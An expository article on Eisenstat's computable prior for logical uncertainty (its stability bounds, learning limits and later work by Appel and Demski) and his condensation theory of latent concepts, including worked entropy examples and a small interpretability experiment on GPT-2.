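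This argument also shows that the limit depends only on which combinations the announcements eventually exclude. The set of announced sentences determines those combinations, so the order of the announcements doesn't affect the limit. If the announcements eventually include every theorem of PA, the limit is a probability distribution over the complete and consistent extensions of PA.

To approximate the probability of φ, a program can list the possible sequences of draws and add up the probabilities of those that decide φ each way. Each draw has at least a μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) chance of deciding φ, so the program can calculate in advance how many draws it must consider. In the example above, the chance that *b* is still undecided after ten draws is at most 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%.

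No program can compute the limit. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) that no computable probability function can both give every theorem of PA probability 1 and add up correctly over sentences that PA proves incompatible. At best, a program can approach such a function in the limit, with no way to compute how close it is. The Eisenstat prior remains computable at every finite stage because it only has to be consistent with Boolean logic and the theorems announced so far.

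### The price of stability

The bounds are weak for most sentences. Since the weights in μ add up to 1, at most 99 sentences can have a weight above 1%, and for all the others the guaranteed minimum is 1% or less. A troll may still be able to move the probabilities of these sentences across most of the range, although convergence prevents large swings from continuing forever.

Checking propositional consistency also takes a lot of computation. A truth table doubles in size with each additional basic sentence. But the prior must give every unsatisfiable Boolean formula probability zero from the start, however hard it is to discover that it is unsatisfiable. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, objects that this rules out the uncertainty real reasoners plainly have about hard Boolean problems.

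The most serious drawback is that an agent with this prior learns poorly. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski writes that "Sam's prior is dumb". The agent does not look for hidden rules behind the announcements and assumes that if a general law exists, someone will eventually announce the law itself. Seeing a thousand instances of a pattern therefore gives it no general reason to expect the next one. It also keeps treating future announcements as random draws from μ, even when a troll has obviously been choosing them.

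A logical inductor does much better here because a trader who spots a pattern can profit from it without predicting anything else. Garrabrant explained why in a reply to cousin_it (2018), in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1 and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. A Bayesian mixture might include a hypothesis that predicts all the odd bits correctly but occasionally gives an even bit a 90% chance of being 0. The hypothesis loses credibility on that bit, regains it on the odd bits and then distorts the mixture's predictions again. In a logical inductor, traders who bet only on the even bits can correct the error. Garrabrant added that this objection to the Bayesian mixture applies only when the prior gives the real world probability zero, but he considers mathematics too complicated for any single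 hypothesis to predict in full.

A logical inductor can also take in theorems in any order without a model of where they come from. The Eisenstat prior's advantages are that it is an ordinary prior updated by Bayes' rule, and that a program can approximate it to a chosen accuracy in a known time.

### Appel's attempt to add learning

Alex Appel tried to keep these advantages while allowing the agent to discover rules. In Appel's version, propositional consistency is only one of many possible constraints. A constraint is a program that reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a fixed time. The imagined process repeats three steps:

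1. It samples a program at random and adds it to a pool if the program accepts the whole list so far.
2. It draws a sentence φ and tests whether each program in the pool would accept φ or not-φ as the next entry. It discards any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Some of the remaining programs accept only φ and others only not-φ. The process adds φ or not-φ to the list with a probability proportional to the total weight of the programs on each side, and discards the losing side.

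If the announcements are true theorems, a constraint that holds in reality is never discarded, while any other constraint is discarded as soon as an announcement violates it. The agent could learn to trust a powerful calculator this way, because a program can quickly check the constraint "reject any list that contradicts the calculator's reported output".

Appel hoped that a constraint that is easy to check could also replace full propositional consistency. It would reject a list only if the list contained some sentences, an implication from them to not-φ, and φ itself. In an update to the post, Appel identified a flaw. Such a constraint can accept a list that contains *a*, *b*, "*a* implies φ" and "*b* implies not-φ", since neither φ nor not-φ is on the list yet. It must then reject both φ and not-φ, so the process discards the list. The agent ends up nearly certain that the rule has held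 so far and will fail at some point.

Appel's possible repair is to let the process halt in such cases and calculate the probability of φ only from runs that reach φ or not-φ. According to a later note, a program could still approximate the result in a known time, though with very loose bounds, but the post does not include the proof.

### Later work

Two years later, *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* asked whether any prior could combine Eisenstat's stability with rich learning. Demski considers a listener who hears a speaker make a series of claims. The listener believes the speaker is honest. The probabilities the listener gives to a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1. For every set of sentences that a program could list, the listener thinks the speaker might be listing that set.

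1. One possibility is that the speaker is listing the theorems of PA. If the claims keep fitting this hypothesis, its probability rises above 50%.
2. The listener now gives each theorem a probability above 50% of appearing eventually. Since the speaker is honest, the theorem itself must be at least as probable.
3. Every sentence that PA refutes therefore has a probability below 50%. As in Garrabrant's proof, a program that computed these probabilities could tell theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible.

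Demski calls the result a "Theorem(/Conjecture)" and leaves some formal details open. It does not directly address trollability, but it suggests that the Eisenstat prior is computable partly because it learns so little. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, replied that the trouble comes from assuming that everything the speaker will ever say is honest. She suggested that an agent could instead assume that the speaker's claims over the next 1,000 steps are correct. The agent would then need partial hypotheses, which don't predict everything, and using them would take it outside standard Bayesian reasoning. Demski liked the idea but found it unsatisfying that such an agent could not even conceive of perfect honesty.

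Researchers who study heuristic arguments face a similar problem. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) consider three unknown numbers, each either +1 or −1, whose sum a reasoner estimates as 0. A proof that the first is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid proof has made the estimate worse. They conclude that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. They therefore propose a test for any method of weighing heuristic arguments. Once the method has been given a good argument, further arguments should barely change its estimate, even if an adversary picks them. This test is stricter than Eisenstat's bounds, which allow large changes. They cite Demski's 2012 prior and logical induction, but object that such systems would have to learn from experience to trust a good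 heuristic argument rather than recognise it directly.

Logical induction is still a more common point of reference than Eisenstat's prior. *Math for AI safety*, from September 2026, offers logical induction as one way for a program to form graded expectations about another program's behaviour before it finds a proof. Mercier and colleagues, who cite neither logical induction nor Eisenstat's prior, end their paper by asking for a computable probability function that "learns *logically*", so that an agent that has learned A and "A implies B" becomes certain of B. Any computable prior that respects Boolean logic would do this, including Eisenstat's, which also prevents the order of the theorems from affecting the limit.

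## Condensation: which concepts organise information well

Eisenstat's 2025 paper "Condensation: a theory of concepts" is about which latent variables a reasoner should posit behind its data. A latent variable is a quantity that isn't observed directly, such as the unknown bias of a coin behind a series of flips. An agent with the Eisenstat prior posits no such variables behind the sentences it receives. The same data usually allow many different sets of latent variables. Eisenstat defines a measure of how well a set organises the data and proves that any two sets that score well enough must roughly agree. Alfred Harwood, who began a detailed explanation of the paper in November 2026 under the title *Condensation*, reports that he and several other people found it hard to read.

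### Retrieval instead of compression

The entropy of a variable is roughly the average number of bits that the best code needs to record its value, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A good compression program shrinks a long record close to its entropy but usually scrambles it. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski gives the example of a weather diary where sunny, cloudy and rainy days are equally common. No whole number of binary digits matches a probability of one third, so the shortest code uses single digits to hold information about several days, and looking up one day means decoding others as well.

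Condensation measures how much text has to be fetched to answer questions, instead of the total length of the record. Demski's review of Eisenstat's paper, *Condensation*, explains this with an information desk whose clerks work from reference notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. A notebook on differential equations might be tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. If the equations were instead copied into the notebooks on those two subjects, the clerk would fetch them twice whenever a visitor asked about both.

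In Eisenstat's terms, the answers are the given variables, or givens, and the notebooks are the latent variables. The tags are the contribution relation, which specifies which givens each latent contributes to. Every given must be exactly computable from the latents that contribute to it. The givens need not be raw observations, since dividing experience into variables already requires some concepts. The latents may also contain information that the givens lack, so a new concept need not be definable in terms of the old ones.

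Write Y(A) for the latent that contributes to exactly the givens in the set A, and H for entropy. The two scores for a set of questions Q are:

- Simple score: the sum of H(Y(A)) over every A that overlaps Q.
- Conditioned score: the same sum, but with each H(Y(A)) replaced by the entropy that Y(A) still has once one knows every Y(B) whose set B contains all of A and more.

The conditioned score is fairer because a clerk who fetches Y(A) always fetches these broader latents too, and can use them to decode Y(A). For example, a text on fluid mechanics can be shorter if its reader also has a text on differential equations.

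Neither score can be lower than the entropy of the answers, because the fetched latents determine the answers. If the conditioned score equals that entropy for every set of questions, the arrangement is a perfect condensation. It is then the best possible arrangement for each set, so it doesn't matter how often visitors ask each set.

### A worked example

Let Z, E1 and E2 be independent fair bits, and let the two given variables be X1 = (Z, E1) and X2 = (Z, E2). Each has an entropy of 2 bits, but together they have only 3, because they share Z. The table compares three ways to store X1 and X2.

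| Arrangement | Cost of one question | Cost of both questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for Z, E1 and E2 | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| One notebook per question | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| A single notebook for everything | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| *Entropy of the answers* | *2 bits* | *3 bits* |

Only the first arrangement is perfect. It tags Z with both questions and each of the other bits with one. Keeping one notebook per question stores Z twice, and keeping a single notebook makes a visitor with one question read a bit irrelevant to it. If visitors never asked two questions together, one notebook per question would do just as well as the separate latents, and there would be no reason to treat Z as a concept of its own.

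### When no perfect condensation exists

Now let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits and X3 their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each given has an entropy of 1 bit. Any two together have an entropy of 2 bits, and so do all three, because any two determine the third. Suppose there were a perfect condensation, and consider how much each latent adds to the conditioned score.

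1. All the latents together add 2 bits, the entropy of the three givens.
2. Asking for X1 and X2 also costs 2 bits. This leaves out only the latent that contributes to X3 alone, so that latent adds nothing. By symmetry, neither do the latents for X1 alone and X2 alone.
3. Asking for X1 costs 1 bit. The latents left out must add the other bit, and the only one that can is the latent shared by X2 and X3. By symmetry, the latent for each pair adds 1 bit.
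4. The three pairs already add 3 bits, which is 1 more than the total. The latent shared by all three givens would need an entropy of −1 bit, which is impossible.

Demski attributes such failures to interaction information, a measure of what three or more variables share, which can be negative. This example also has no nearly perfect condensation. By the same count, the excess bits read for the three single questions and for all three together must total at least 1. One arrangement that achieves this minimum stores X1 for questions 1 and 3, and X2 for questions 2 and 3. Only question 3 on its own then requires reading an excess bit. Storing X1 and X3, or X2 and X3, works equally well, so two people could organise these data differently without either having the better scheme.

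Eisenstat proves that a perfect condensation must meet two conditions. First, any single given that a latent contributes to is enough to determine that latent. In the earlier example, either X1 or X2 alone determines Z. Second, each latent is independent of all the others except the narrower ones below it, conditional on the broader latents above it.

### Why good condensations agree

A short argument shows why perfect condensations of two givens agree. Suppose Alice has one with shared latent W, and Bob has one with shared latent V and a leftover latent for each given.

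1. Alice can compute W from X1, and Bob can compute X1 from V and his first leftover. For a fixed V, W therefore depends only on the first leftover.
2. By the same reasoning with X2, W depends only on the second leftover.
3. The two leftovers are independent once V is fixed. A quantity that one can compute from either of them alone cannot vary, so V determines W.
4. Exchanging Alice and Bob shows that W determines V.

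The narrower latents need not match one by one. In the worked example, Bob could store the exclusive-or of Z and E1 where Alice stores E1. His scores would be just as good, and he could still recover X1 because he also fetches Z. Alice's E1 alone gives no information about Bob's bit, but either bit can be computed from the other together with Z. Eisenstat's result for perfect condensations therefore compares each latent together with all those above it.

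The objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8) extends this to imperfect cases. If two condensations of the same givens are both nearly perfect, their latents approximately determine each other. The theorem limits how much uncertainty about the first condensation's latents can remain after learning a suitable collection of the second's. The limit depends on how well the first condensation's latents can be recovered from the givens and how closely the second's satisfy the independence condition. The collection may need to be somewhat larger than the exact counterpart, because information can leak into neighbouring latents.

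The theorem assumes that both people start from the same givens and that good condensations of them exist. The exclusive-or example shows that the second assumption can fail. The paper also gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation.

### Comparison with natural latents

John Wentworth's theory of natural latents is also an attempt to explain why different minds might arrive at the same concepts. A natural latent is a single variable that can be recovered from any one of the observations and that, once known, makes them independent of each other. The argument about Alice and Bob uses just these two properties, and the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensation.

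Condensation and Wentworth's theory of natural latents translate into each other fairly directly. Placing a natural latent above all the givens, with each given's remaining information below it, produces a condensation with at most about twice the error. Conversely, for any group of givens in a good condensation, the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a weaker kind of natural latent, which can be recovered from all but one of the group. Condensation therefore adds a way to describe many overlapping concepts at once. It also covers information that belongs to only one given, which Demski believes Wentworth's theory leaves out.

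Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests a single correct way to represent the world, whereas Eisenstat is looking for common ground between agents. Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, since it also gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct. Eisenstat's earlier work with Garrabrant and others on *Factored space models* deals with the related problem of how to describe causal relations between variables at different levels of abstraction.

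### Almost perfect condensation

A perfect condensation requires every single given to reveal the latents that contribute to it. One flip says little about a coin's bias, although a thousand flips say a lot. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, with three conditions:

- There are not too many latents.
- Any large enough sample of the givens that a latent contributes to nearly determines that latent.
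- Take two collections of latents, each of which includes everything above its members. Once one knows the latents they have in common, the two collections are nearly independent.

Eisenstat's example is a bag of biased dice. Each given is the sum of two dice rolls, and each die appears in many of the sums. With suitable numbers, the biases of the dice are the shared latents, and each sum has its own latent for its remaining randomness.

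How closely two such condensations match depends on whether they are well-separated, Eisenstat's term for having latents that contribute to clearly different sets of givens. If both are well-separated, their latents should pair off one to one. If only one is, the other's latents should fall into groups, each matching one latent of the well-separated condensation. If neither is, each latent should still be nearly determined by a few latents of the other condensation. Eisenstat presented these consequences informally, without proofs, and asked how the new conditions relate to the original scores. That question has since been partly answered. A conditioned score close to its minimum implies the second and third conditions, but the converse needs a stronger version of the second.

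Counting givens is a crude way to measure how much they reveal. If a latent describes the shape of a coloured region, a hundred measurements in one corner reveal less about it than a hundred spread over the whole region. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a relation that reflects this geometry. Another difficulty arises with a picture of a tree. To separate the latent for the whole tree from the latent for one branch, one should be able to infer the tree without any measurements of the branch, but those measurements may be needed if the branch is a large part of the tree.

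Eisenstat proposes two models from statistical physics as test cases, because they have structure at every scale. One is the random walk, in which each step goes up or down with equal probability. One can choose a time near the middle, record the position there as a latent, and then divide each half in the same way. Any choice of dividing times satisfies the independence condition exactly, so nothing singles out one choice. If one person divides a walk of 1,000 steps at step 500 and another at step 480, their top latents typically differ by four or five units. Each person's latents still nearly determine the other's, but it may take several of one person's latents to determine a single latent of the other's. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best agreement possible in this model.

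The harder case is the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each point on a grid is up or down and neighbours tend to align. Near a critical temperature, it forms regions of every size, with smaller ones inside larger ones. Physicists describe it with coarse-grained variables that summarise blocks of points, and they can choose the blocks in different ways. Eisenstat wants to know what the objectivity theorem implies about how two such descriptions are related.

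### Condensing a single data set

The scores above depend on a probability distribution over what the data might have been. Kolmogorov condensation, which Eisenstat is also developing, applies to a single data set. It replaces variables with strings, and entropy with the length of the shortest program that prints a string. So far, a worked-out sketch establishes agreement between two such condensations only for particular arrangements of latents.

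*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a simpler version and applies it to an image of two red squares on black. A main program draws the image using a list of strings. One string describes red squares in general, and two more describe the individual squares. To score a set of pixels, one deletes as many strings as possible while the program still draws those pixels correctly, then adds up the lengths of what is left. A whole square needs the main program, the general string and its own string, so its score is close to the best possible. A single pixel from the square needs the same three, so it scores badly.

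This version fails on a long random sequence in which 70% of the digits are 1. The ideal condensation would have one latent for the 70% and one for each digit. With the best code, each digit takes 0.88 bits on average, but no string for a single digit can be shorter than 1 bit. Knowing the 70% therefore saves nothing unless one groups digits, and then questions about single digits take more bits to answer. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski suggests letting symbols count as different numbers of bits, with likelier symbols counting as fewer, but is unsure how to work this out fully. According to *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, Eisenstat has an approach, possibly unfinished, in which the top latent assigns probabilities to the other latents, and the number of bits each one counts as depends on its probability. A 1 would then count as about 0.51 bits and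 a 0 as about 1.74, which gives the right average.

### Criticisms and uses

Demski's main objection in *Condensation* is that the theory ignores limits on computation. The clerks can do unlimited computation on the notebooks' contents, whereas a real mind has limited time to think. He also finds the retrieval rule artificial. The theorems require that visitors can ask several questions at once and that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag, and he sees little justification for either assumption beyond the results it makes possible.

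If the rule were relaxed so that the clerks could choose what to fetch by any method, the best plan would be to compress the answer to each possible request separately and fetch only that, which would leave no reason to have shared concepts. Demski suggests penalising storage as well as retrieval. Minimising storage alone would favour compressing everything together, while minimising retrieval alone would favour separate answers. He expects that useful abstractions might appear between these extremes.

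He nevertheless sees two possible uses in interpretability, the study of the inner workings of machine-learning models. Researchers could treat a neural network's internal activity as the givens and look for latents that condense it, or they could design new models that store information in condensed form. A commenter on his review proposed applying the theory to the memory of AI systems that already store documents with tags or summaries.

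An experiment in April 2026 tried the first approach on small language models, including GPT-2 small. It extracted features in three ways: with a sparse autoencoder, which learns features that are rarely active; with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation; and at random. It then converted each feature into an on/off latent, tagged it with the word positions it correlated with, and calculated a condensation score.

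On artificial data with seven known shared concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible improvement and did much better than the other methods. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, but by a smaller margin. Principal component analysis did best on a task where the model had to identify which of 50 words had been repeated. On that task, the autoencoder's top features each picked out a single word, while the main components split the list more broadly. Four features that each identify one word in 50 carry about 0.6 bits in total, whereas four that are each active for a fifth of the words can carry up to 2.9 bits.

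The score can therefore show whether a method suits the kind of concept in the data. However, the results depend on many choices about how to turn features into latents, and on random passages from the web, no method clearly beat storing each word separately. The experiment also did not test the objectivity theorem. A future experiment could do so by training autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether those that score well find the same concepts.
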